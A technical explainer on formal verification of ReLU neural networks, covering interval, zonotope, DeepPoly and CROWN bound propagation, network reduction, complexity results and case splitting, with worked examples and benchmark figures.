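# Abstraction in neural network verification: bound propagation, neuron merging and linear combinations of basis neurons

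## What is being verified, and two ways to simplify it

Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained network meets a stated requirement for every input in a given set. The set is usually infinite, such as all images that differ slightly from one photograph, or all positions of an approaching aircraft within some range. Testing can't provide such a proof because it only checks the inputs that are run. The demand for proofs comes largely from the sensitivity of networks to small changes. A change that a person would barely notice can flip a network's answer, and Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, give this as a reason to verify networks before they are used in safety-critical applications. Exact proofs take a lot of computation, so most practical methods first simplify either the sets of values that pass through the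 network or the network itself.

### The network and the question

A feedforward neural network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron outputs one number. To compute it, the neuron multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (its bias) and applies an activation function to the total. Most verification research concerns one activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x). It keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. With the weights of layer i in a matrix Wᵢ, its biases in a vector bᵢ and its output values in a vector zᵢ, the whole layer is one formula:

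zᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here z₀ is the network's input. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. The output layer normally omits the ReLU. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during verification.

A small network from *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) illustrates most of what follows. It has one input x, two hidden neurons with values ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and one output, which is the first hidden value plus twice the second. For x = 3, the hidden values are 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For x = −3, they are 0 and 3, and the output is 6.

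Verification checks whether a network maps any input in a given set to an output in a forbidden set. The property holds if no input does, and any input that does is a counterexample. Verifiers often work with a single output and a single threshold. Elboher and colleagues point out that this form also covers many requirements on several outputs, because a few extra neurons can reduce them to a requirement on one output, for example by computing the difference between two scores.

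In experiments, researchers most often try to verify local robustness. A classifier outputs one score per label and picks the label with the best score. It is locally robust at an input x₀, for a perturbation radius r, if it gives x₀'s label to every input whose values each differ from those of x₀ by at most r. The input set is then a box around x₀, and the forbidden outputs are those in which another label has the best score. Each proof covers only one such box, so proving robustness at a thousand images takes a thousand proofs.

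The radius strongly affects both the answer and how long it takes to compute. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested one aircraft-control network at five input points and five radii. Around one point, they found a differently labelled input for r = 0.05 and proved that none exists for r = 0.025. Around another, the network was robust at every radius they tried, but the proof took 6 seconds at r = 0.01 and about four hours at r = 0.1. They also stated a global version of the property, which compares two copies of the network on all pairs of nearby inputs, but could prove it only for small networks.

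### The usual test networks

Three sources of test problems recur in the literature, and two of them are image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, so a network that takes them as input has 784 inputs and ten outputs. CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes, such as birds and trucks, with 3,072 input values each. For fully connected image networks, authors usually give the size in a shorthand such as 6x100, which means six hidden layers of 100 neurons each, 600 in total.

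ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It was originally a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, and engineers explored replacing the table with neural networks that would fit in under three megabytes. They produced 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers, and five outputs. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

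Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead under certain conditions. Earlier certification work on the system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a bad answer between the simulated points. For one property, the verifier found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest that still includes these problems, as 186 separate questions with a limit of 116 seconds each, alongside 7x250 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

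ACAS Xu and the image networks are difficult to verify in different ways, so a method that does well on one may not do well on the other. ACAS Xu has few inputs, but its properties can span large regions of the input space. The image networks have hundreds or thousands of inputs, each limited to a narrow interval.

### Why exact answers are expensive

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A verifier must be sound, because an unsound one, like testing, cannot guarantee that a property holds. Many methods give up completeness and sometimes return "unknown".

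Both words describe an algorithm, and the program that implements it can fall short. Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. Its designers measured the accumulated rounding error and reset the calculation when the error grew too large, but they conceded that this does not guarantee soundness. The problem has not gone away. The 2026 competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and took away 150 for an incorrect one, and Ladner and colleagues still list eight of the thirteen tools with at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. (One tool accounts for 955 of these, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug.)

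*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes case-splitting, the direct way to get an exact answer for ReLU networks. Every ReLU neuron is either active, when it passes its total on unchanged, or inactive, when it outputs zero. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a set of linear equations and inequalities, and linear programming can answer the question quickly. In the tiny network above, the case x ≥ 0 gives the output x and the case x ≤ 0 gives −2x, so for inputs between −1 and 1 the largest output is 2. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which for one ACAS Xu network is 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

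A cleverer algorithm can avoid most of these cases most of the time, but probably not all of them on every network, because the problem is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for all verification questions would also give a fast method for a huge class of problems for which nobody knows one. The proof translates one such problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, build the translation from small parts:

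- Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and 1 − x expresses "not".
- The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. It therefore computes a clause.
- The output adds up the clauses. It can reach the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies them all.
- Inputs such as 0.4 would spoil the translation, so each input also feeds a check, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

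This check fixes a gap in the original proof by Katz and colleagues, whose version let intermediate values through, although their conclusion was right. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. The organisers of the 2026 competition used the same idea in one of their benchmarks, which consists of 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with known answers and is meant to catch verifiers that make mistakes.

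The same paper shows that verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs and purely linear neurons the network has. This matters for network reduction because the difficulty comes from having to consider whether ReLUs are active or inactive, and removing neurons removes some of those choices. Many ReLUs stay in one state throughout the input set and need no splitting. Only unstable ReLUs, whose total can be either negative or positive within the set, add cases. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a network is rewritten to make it harder to verify. The rewritten network computes exactly the same function but has more unstable neurons.

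A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each, so one can verify it by checking every region. With d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer, the number of regions grows at most like n to the power (ℓ − 1)d, which is exponential in both depth and input dimension. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this brute-force method is essentially the best possible in the worst case, provided that the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis is an unproved but widely used assumption about how long solving 3-SAT must take.

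Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no sound and complete verifier can run in polynomial expected time on every network, even after random noise has disturbed every weight and bias. The hard cases therefore do not depend on finely tuned weights. But the theorem still starts from a network that an adversary picked, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

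Verification is often easier in practice than in theory. Reluplex first ignores the ReLU constraints, then repairs the violated ones, and splits on a neuron only after repeated repairs. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. Even so, one property took more than four and a half days of computing for 41 of the networks and remained undecided for the other four. Verifiers have improved greatly since then. In 2026 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the competition's main track. That share depends on which questions people submit, and it is easy to find harder ones. In a separate run on six image classifiers trained to be robust, the same tool failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each. For one of the classifiers, the failure rate was 14%.

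### Two meanings of "abstraction"

Researchers use the word "abstraction" for two different ways to avoid this computation. The first, called abstract interpretation, keeps the network as it is and simplifies the sets of values that pass through it. It runs the network on a simple description of a set of inputs instead of on single inputs. The simplest description is an interval for each neuron. In the tiny network, an input between −1 and 1 puts both hidden values between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 3. This range is an over-approximation because it includes every output the network can produce and some that it cannot (the true maximum is 2). It is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 3.5, but not that it never exceeds 2.5, although that is also true. The range is too wide because the intervals do not record that the two hidden neurons are never positive together.

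More detailed descriptions of the set lose less precision. Ladner and Althoff use zonotopes, sets formed from a centre point and a list of directions along which one may move a limited distance either way. The linear part of a layer transforms a zonotope exactly, so error enters only at the activation functions. DeepPoly, a widely used method of this family, instead gives each neuron linear lower and upper bounds. All these methods are sound but, on their own, incomplete. They also do not produce a smaller network. In *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023) stress that the simplification exists only during the verification run, so nobody can inspect it afterwards or use it in another tool.

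The other meaning is network reduction, which replaces the network with one that has fewer neurons and verifies the smaller network instead. For inputs between −1 and 1, a network with the single hidden neuron ReLU(1.5 − 0.5x) can stand in for the tiny network, because its output is never lower than the original's. Its largest output on that range is 2, so the original never exceeds 2, which the intervals could not prove. Elboher and colleagues build their reduced networks on the same principle, that if the reduced network's output is at least as high as the original's for every input, any upper bound on the reduced network's output also holds for the original.

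If the reduced network meets the requirement, so does the original, but the converse does not hold. Suppose the output must stay below 1.2 for inputs between 0 and 1. The original network outputs x on this range, so it meets the requirement, but the reduced network outputs 1.5 at x = 0 and violates it. An input that violates the requirement only in the reduced network is called a spurious counterexample. The remedy is refinement, which makes the reduced network more precise but usually adds some neurons.

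The two kinds of abstraction work well together because a reduced network is still a network, so it can be checked with any verifier that accepts its format, including one based on intervals or zonotopes. Ladner and Althoff combine them more closely by constructing the reduced network while propagating a zonotope through the original, using the bounds found so far to decide which neurons to merge.

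Engineers commonly shrink networks by pruning, which deletes weights or neurons that seem to matter little, or by distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. Both can preserve accuracy on test data very well, but neither comes with a bound on how far the small network may stray from the large one on untested inputs. Without a formal link, Chau and colleagues write, verifying the smaller network "is of no use to verifying the original one". For example, deleting the tiny network's second hidden neuron leaves ReLU(x), which matches the original on every input from 0 upwards. If the test data contained no negative inputs, the pruning would appear to change nothing. One could then correctly prove that the pruned network never outputs more than 1 for inputs between −1 and 1, even though the original outputs 2 at x = −1. The proof would still be useful to someone who intends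 to deploy the pruned network itself.

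## How DeepPoly bounds a network's outputs

DeepPoly uses bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of every neuron, layer by layer, from the input set to the outputs. The simplest form of bound propagation is interval arithmetic, which loses information, and DeepPoly is mainly a way to address that loss.

### Intervals and what they lose

Interval arithmetic computes an upper bound on a neuron's value before ReLU by multiplying each positive weight by the upper bound of its input and each negative weight by the lower bound, then adding the products and the bias. It swaps the two bounds to compute the lower bound. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of the interval gives the interval of the output. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

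A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, shows what goes wrong:

s = x₁ + x₂
t = x₁ − x₂
y = ReLU(s) + ReLU(t)

This network is the first part of an example in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), which introduced DeepPoly. Interval bounds place s and t between −2 and 2, their ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, and y between 0 and 4. The true maximum of y is 2. If s and t are both positive, y is s + t = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one of them is positive, y equals that one, which is also at most 2.

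As in the tiny network, the intervals don't capture how the neurons are related, so they allow y to reach 4, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at the same time. In a deep network the error accumulates, because every layer starts from intervals that are already too wide.

### Zonotopes: AI2 and DeepZ

Zonotopes keep track of some of these relations. Each neuron's value becomes a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms:

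z = c + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + aₚeₚ, with every eᵢ between −1 and 1

Neurons share noise terms, which preserves the dependencies between neurons. In the example, x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so s = e₁ + e₂ and t = e₁ − e₂. Adding s and t correctly cancels e₂ and gives 2e₁.

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) presents a verifier of the same name that can run a network on boxes, zonotopes or general polyhedra. The paper compares the three on the points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around these points contains nine integer points, the zonotope seven and the polyhedron five. The paper then applies a linear map whose first output is 2x₁ − x₂ and tries to prove that this output is never below −2. The zonotope and the polyhedron succeed, but the box fails because its lower bound is −3. Polyhedra are the most precise, but their number of constraints can grow exponentially, so they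 are impractical for networks with thousands of neurons.

AI2 handles a ReLU by cutting the zonotope in two where the neuron's total is zero, setting that coordinate to zero in the negative part, and covering both parts with a new zonotope. The cut pieces are generally not zonotopes, so the new zonotope includes extra points at each step. Gehr and colleagues still proved robustness properties of convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons. In a convolutional network, each neuron looks at a small patch of the previous layer, and many neurons share the same weights. On fully connected networks with at least 1,200 neurons, AI2 took minutes and Reluplex took hours. The tests used ten images per dataset and a perturbation that brightened already bright pixels.

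A faster ReLU rule came from Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), who called their verifier DeepZ. Suppose the total x lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. DeepZ encloses the graph of ReLU in a parallelogram with two vertical sides and picks the slope that gives the smallest area:

output = λx + μ + μe, where λ = u/(u − l), μ = −ul/(2(u − l)), and e is a new noise term

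In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so λ and μ are both ½. The two ReLU outputs add up to y = 1 + e₁ + ½e₃ + ½e₄, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound improves from 4 to 3, but the lower bound gets worse because the parallelogram includes negative values, which ReLU never outputs. Every unstable neuron also adds a noise term that DeepZ must carry through all later layers, so the analysis slows down as the perturbation radius grows.

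### What DeepPoly stores for each neuron

DeepPoly drops the requirement that the two sloping lines be parallel. It treats a neuron's total and its ReLU output as separate variables, and for each variable it stores four items:

- a linear lower bound, written in terms of earlier variables
- a linear upper bound, also in terms of earlier variables
- two numbers, l and u, between which the value must lie

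For a total, both linear bounds are just the weighted sum that defines it, so nothing is lost. Only the ReLU needs rules. If u ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0. If l ≥ 0, the output is exactly x. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable and DeepPoly uses

upper line: u(x − l)/(u − l)
lower line: 0 or x

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, from (l, 0) to (u, u). ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above that line. The lower line is either y = 0 or y = x, both of which stay on or below the graph. DeepPoly chooses the one that leaves the smaller triangle between the upper and lower lines. The triangle's area is ½u(u − l) with y = 0 and ½(−l)(u − l) with y = x, so DeepPoly uses y = 0 when u ≤ −l and y = x otherwise.

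For l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is 0.75(x + 1). The triangle has area 6 with the lower line 0 and area 2 with the lower line x, so DeepPoly uses x. DeepZ's parallelogram has area −lu, which is 3 here. DeepPoly's triangle is never larger than the parallelogram, and the two areas are equal only when u = −l.

When DeepPoly uses the line x as the lower bound, it also records l, not 0, as the smallest possible output, even though a ReLU output is never negative. The method depends on the two numbers enclosing every value that the two lines allow, and the line x allows negative values.

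Keeping both lower lines would be more precise, since ReLU lies above both. Singh and colleagues rule this out because a neuron in the next layer with p positive weights on such variables could then have up to 2ᵖ lower bounds, one for each way of choosing a line per variable. Keeping one lower and one upper line limits each variable to two bounds.

### Substituting back to the input

DeepPoly uses the linear bounds to compute the numbers l and u for a new total. It substitutes the previous layer's lines, then the lines of the layer before, and continues until only the inputs remain. This is called back-substitution. Substituting the previous layer's l and u instead would be interval arithmetic again and would lose the benefit of the linear bounds. The sign of each variable's coefficient decides which line to use. For an upper bound, DeepPoly replaces a variable with its upper line if the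 coefficient is positive and its lower line if it is negative. For a lower bound, it does the reverse.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 give both ReLUs the upper line ½x + 1. The upper bound on y is then

y ≤ (½s + 1) + (½t + 1)
= ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 2
= x₁ + 2
≤ 3

x₂ cancels, as it does with the zonotope. The lower bound is tighter than DeepZ's because the two triangles have equal area and DeepPoly chooses the line 0 in a tie. This gives y ≥ 0 + 0 = 0, which is exact.

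The upper bound still exceeds the true maximum by 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both totals are 1 and both ReLUs output 1, but the upper line passes through 1.5, so each neuron adds an error of 0.5. Splitting the problem into cases by the sign of s or t would reduce this error, but better lower lines would not, because the calculation uses only upper lines.

Once only inputs remain, the last step is a formula. If the input set is a box with centre x₀ and radius r, the largest value of a linear expression a·x + b on it is

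a·x₀ + b + r(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_d|)

and the smallest has a minus sign before r. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which uses DeepPoly, gives the same formula for other ways of measuring distance, with a different norm of a in place of the sum.

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes back-substitution as a greedy way to solve a linear program approximately. An exact solution would require maximising and minimising each neuron's total subject to all the lines and intervals found so far, which would take too long. Substituting back through more layers usually tightens a bound, but not always, so the analysis in *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) records the bound at each layer along the way and keeps the tightest.

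To prove robustness, DeepPoly bounds the differences between outputs. The full example network has a second hidden layer and two outputs. With d = ReLU(s) − ReLU(t), the first output is ReLU(y) + ReLU(d) + 1 and the second is ReLU(d). DeepPoly bounds the first between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that the first output is always larger. DeepPoly therefore adds a variable for the difference, which simplifies to ReLU(y) + 1 because ReLU(d) cancels, and bounds it between 1 and 4. The difference is always positive, so every input in the box gets the same label. In a network with more labels, DeepPoly bounds the difference between the expected label's output and each other label's output, and returns "unknown" if any lower bound is zero or less.

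DeepPoly's bounds are sound because every line is a valid bound on its neuron, and the sign rule ensures that a substitution can only lower a lower bound or raise an upper one. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) uses DeepPoly as a standard case for checking such arguments by machine, which becomes useful as people design rules for more kinds of layer.

### Other activation functions

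The same scheme works for any activation function that one can enclose between two lines. Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped curves, which bend upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. Call the function g. Since g always increases, the output lies between g(l) and g(u). DeepPoly uses two slopes, that of the straight line between the ends of the curve and the smaller of the two slopes of the curve at its ends:

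λ = (g(u) − g(l))/(u − l)
λ′ = min(g′(l), g′(u))

The lower line starts at the left end of the curve, with slope λ if l > 0 and λ′ otherwise. The upper line ends at the right end, with slope λ if u ≤ 0 and λ′ otherwise. A line with slope λ is a safe bound because it joins the two ends of the curve, so it lies below the curve where the curve bends downwards and above it where the curve bends upwards. A line with slope λ′ is safe because the curve is at least that steep everywhere between l and u, so the lower line stays below the curve and the upper line stays above it.

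Convolutional layers need no new rule because they are weighted sums. Max pooling outputs the largest of several values. DeepPoly handles it exactly if one input's lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others. Otherwise, it uses the input with the highest lower bound as the output's lower bound and a crude constant as the upper bound.

### Cost and rounding

Back-substitution takes most of the time. In a network with L layers of at most n neurons, bounding a single neuron takes on the order of n²L steps, so bounding the whole network takes on the order of n³L². Doubling the width multiplies the work by about eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by about four. Users can trade precision for speed by stopping the substitution a few layers back and inserting the numeric bounds stored there.

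The bounds for neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other, so a computer can calculate them in parallel. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, a slide presentation of the 2020 work on GPUs, reports the same precision as DeepPoly and much shorter running times on most networks. One exception it reports is networks trained with projected gradient descent (PGD), a method that searches for perturbed images that fool the network and trains on them.

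DeepPoly also accounts for rounding. Computers store most real numbers only approximately, and the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions, so a bound that is valid in exact arithmetic may be slightly wrong for the network as it runs. DeepPoly replaces every coefficient with a small interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. Rounding can leave an interval that contains both positive and negative values. The sign rule then can't determine which line to use, so DeepPoly uses the neuron's stored numbers. For sigmoid and tanh, rounding can push a line across the curve it should bound, particularly when the perturbation is small. DeepPoly detects this and uses a plain interval instead.

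Singh and colleagues point out that Fast-Lin, a bound propagation method from 2018, lacks this protection. Many verifiers still treat arithmetic as exact. Ladner and colleagues note that the 2026 competition checks counterexamples by running the network in ordinary finite precision, so a counterexample very close to a property's boundary can be valid or invalid depending on the software. PyRAT, a zonotope-based verifier that came third in the competition, offers floating-point soundness when it runs on a CPU.

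### The original experiments

In 2019 Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with AI2, DeepZ and Fast-Lin on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, leaving out images that the network misclassified. All four tools ran on a fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, where DeepPoly was the fastest and proved robustness for the largest share of images. DeepZ and Fast-Lin proved the same share as each other, and AI2 proved a much smaller one. The remaining comparisons were with DeepZ alone. The convolutional networks in the table had been trained with DiffAI, which uses abstract interpretation to make a network easier to prove robust.

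| Dataset | Hidden neurons | Radius r | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,810, fully connected | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST | 4,106, fully connected | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 610, fully connected | 0.001 | 42% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,810, fully connected | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7,178, fully connected | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |
| MNIST | 34,688, convolutional | 0.1 | 97% (5 s) | 97% (50 s) |
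| MNIST | 34,688, convolutional | 0.2 | 79% (7 s) | 78% (61 s) |
| MNIST | 34,688, convolutional | 0.3 | 37% (17 s) | 43% (88 s) |
| MNIST | 88,500, convolutional | 0.1 | 97% (133 s) | 97% (400 s) |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464, convolutional | 0.006 | 50% (39 s) | 52% (322 s) |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464, convolutional | 0.008 | 33% (46 s) | 40% (331 s) |

On the fully connected networks, DeepPoly's proof rate was about 20 percentage points higher than DeepZ's. DeepPoly was also faster, by up to four times on MNIST and seven times on CIFAR-10. It proved more partly because tighter bounds in one layer show more neurons to be stable, and stable neurons have an exact rule, which keeps the bounds in later layers tighter. DeepPoly left fewer unstable neurons than DeepZ on the two MNIST networks where Singh and colleagues counted them.

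The gap was widest on networks with S-shaped activations. DeepPoly proved 80% of the properties of a sigmoid network at r = 0.03, while DeepZ proved 23%. For a tanh network at r = 0.015, DeepPoly proved 94% and DeepZ proved 1%.

DeepPoly's advantage over DeepZ is less clear on convolutional networks. It took three to ten times as long as DeepZ on the networks in the table, because zonotope analysis benefits more from the many zero weights in a convolutional layer. The paper's claim that DeepPoly was always more precise on these benchmarks is also slightly too strong. DeepZ was one point ahead at r = 0.2 on the MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, and it proved slightly more on a smaller DiffAI-trained MNIST network for radii up to 0.10. These exceptions are possible because a smaller area at each neuron makes a tighter final bound likely but not certain.

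These percentages show how many images the method proved robust. The paper does not report how many of the remaining images had real counterexamples, so a figure of 69% could be due to weaknesses in the network or in the method. The radii are also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step of brightness in an 8-bit image is about 0.004, and the CIFAR-10 results for fully connected networks cover changes a quarter that size.

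The paper also presents what it calls the first proof of robustness to rotation with interpolated pixels. The proof covers one image of the digit 3, with each pixel changed by up to 0.001 and the result rotated by any angle between −45 and 65 degrees. A single box around all the resulting images was far too large for a proof, so the method splits the range of angles into 220 pieces of half a degree. It splits each piece into 300 smaller ones to compute a tight box around that piece's images, then runs DeepPoly on the 220 boxes. The proof took about eight minutes.

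### CROWN and the two lines of work

A few months before DeepPoly appeared, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) published CROWN, which computes nearly the same bounds, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. DeepPoly grew out of abstract interpretation, a theory for analysing computer programs, and its paper describes it in terms of abstract domains and transformers. Zhang and colleagues instead wanted to find the largest radius around an image within which no adversarial example can exist. They repeatedly compute bounds for a radius, raising it if the proof succeeds and lowering it if the proof fails.

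CROWN also encloses every activation function between two lines and works backwards from the output to the input, choosing between the lines by the signs of the coefficients. Zhang and colleagues write this as a product of matrices for a whole layer, while Singh and colleagues substitute expressions for one neuron at a time, but the arithmetic is equivalent and the estimated amount of computation is the same. For an unstable ReLU, CROWN has the same upper line as DeepPoly and allows any lower line ax with a between 0 and 1. The recommended choice is a = 1 if u ≥ −l and a = 0 otherwise, again to minimise the area between the lines.

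For ReLU, the two rules therefore differ only when u = −l, where CROWN uses the line x and DeepPoly uses the line 0. That should almost never happen with trained weights, but it does in the worked example, where both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2. CROWN gives the same upper bound of 3, but its lower bound is −2, since y ≥ s + t = 2x₁ ≥ −2, while DeepPoly's is 0.

The methods that preceded them also match. Fast-Lin, which CROWN extends, gives both lines of an unstable ReLU the slope u/(u − l). These lines are the two sloping sides of DeepZ's parallelogram, which explains why DeepZ and Fast-Lin proved identical shares of cases in the experiments. Each research group then improved its method by letting the lower line's slope differ from the upper line's.

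DeepPoly and CROWN have different rules for S-shaped functions. DeepPoly uses the slope λ′, while CROWN uses a line tangent to the curve and finds the point of contact by numerical search. For tanh between −1 and 1, DeepPoly's upper line is on average 0.34 above the curve, and CROWN's is 0.05 above it. But at the right end, where tanh is 0.76, DeepPoly's line meets the curve, while CROWN's reaches 0.87.

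Zhang and colleagues compared their method with Fast-Lin on 100 random test images. For each image, they tested robustness against one randomly chosen wrong label, which is easier to certify than robustness against all wrong labels. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average radius they could certify rose from 0.00823 to 0.00997, and the average time rose from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven such layers, the radius rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169 and the time from 9 to 17 seconds. For networks with more than 10,000 neurons, computing a bound took about a minute on one processor core.

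Later work often treats DeepPoly, CROWN and DeepZ as interchangeable. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that its algorithm could use CROWN or DeepZ instead of DeepPoly, because it needs only linear functions of the input that bound each neuron. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) calls DeepPoly one of the most widely used verifiers based on abstract interpretation.

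CROWN's descendants have been more successful in competition than DeepPoly's. α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2026, adds optimised slopes and case splitting to CROWN's bounds. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the same contest, searches for a counterexample, then tries plain CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and answers "unknown" if none of these settles the question. Its developer entered it partly to find out which benchmarks have become too easy. It finished ninth of thirteen, ahead of several far more complex tools.

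## How DeepPoly-style bounds are tightened

DeepPoly's upper bound on y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is 3, although y never exceeds 2. With more computation, a verifier can reduce such errors by tuning the lines that enclose each ReLU, splitting the problem into cases, adding inequalities or bounding several neurons together. Tuning the lines does not help in this example, for a reason that limits a whole family of methods.

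### The convex relaxation barrier

Back-substitution is a shortcut, but an exact calculation gives the same result. The triangle around an unstable ReLU requires its output to be at least 0, at least the neuron's total, and at most the upper line. These three inequalities define the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU graph between l and u. A linear program can find the largest y that satisfies the inequalities for all the neurons at once, and in the example it is still 3. The triangles allow both ReLUs to output 1.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 because each inequality concerns only one neuron.

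Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. It applies to every method that encloses each ReLU in a convex region based only on that neuron's own total. Such methods can at best match the linear program, whatever slopes they use. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, cite the barrier to explain why single-neuron bounds can be too loose, even though they take little compute.

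Constrained zonotopes, whose noise terms must also satisfy linear inequalities, reach but do not pass the barrier. The version in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) adds two inequalities per unstable ReLU, requiring the output to be at least 0 and at least the total. These inequalities cut DeepZ's parallelogram down to the triangle, so the method keeps both lower lines, while DeepPoly has to choose one. In the example, the inequalities raise DeepZ's lower bound on y from −1 to 0, but the upper bound stays at 3.

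The barrier is narrower than its name suggests, because it applies only to methods that bound each ReLU using its total input, not the individual inputs. The total s is x₁ + x₂ and x₁ is at most 1, so ReLU(s) never exceeds 1 + x₂. Similarly, ReLU(t) never exceeds 1 − x₂. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 2, which is exact, even though each bound concerns only one neuron. However, a ReLU with many inputs can have exponentially many such bounds, so a method has to search for the useful ones.

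### Tuning the slopes

DeepPoly sets the slope α of an unstable ReLU's lower line αx to 0 or 1, whichever gives the relaxation the smaller area, without regard to how the neuron affects the output. α-CROWN instead tunes every α between 0 and 1 to improve the final bound.

Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − x/2 for x between −1 and 1. Its smallest output is 0. Replacing ReLU(x) with its lower bound αx gives (α − ½)x. DeepPoly uses only α = 0 or α = 1, and both give a minimum of −½. Setting α = ½ gives a minimum of 0, which is exact.

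*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* describes the procedure, which starts with interval bounds for every layer and some initial slopes. It then goes through the layers in order, substituting each one back to the input and using the new bounds to recompute the lines for later layers. After each pass, it moves the slopes a small step in the direction that raises the output's lower bound, then brings any slope outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it. DeepPoly is the special case with no tuning steps. Each step requires another full pass of back-substitution, but the bounds are sound at every step, so tuning can stop at any time.

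The upper line has no slope to tune, so the upper bound of 3 in the running example does not change. In a deeper network, tuning can improve upper bounds too, because back-substitution uses a neuron's lower line wherever the neuron's coefficient is negative.

The same paper extends the method to PReLU, an activation function that multiplies negative totals by a learned constant instead of setting them to zero. It tests the method on a network that reconstructs images sent over a wireless channel. Replacing PReLU with ReLU to suit existing verifiers would have lowered the image quality by about two decibels.

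### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound removes the error by splitting the question into cases, bounding each one and splitting again where the bound is too loose. Splitting both neurons of the example leaves no ReLU to approximate:

| Case | y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| s ≥ 0, t ≥ 0 | s + t = 2x₁ | 2 |
| s ≥ 0, t ≤ 0 | s = x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| s ≤ 0, t ≥ 0 | t = x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| s ≤ 0, t ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

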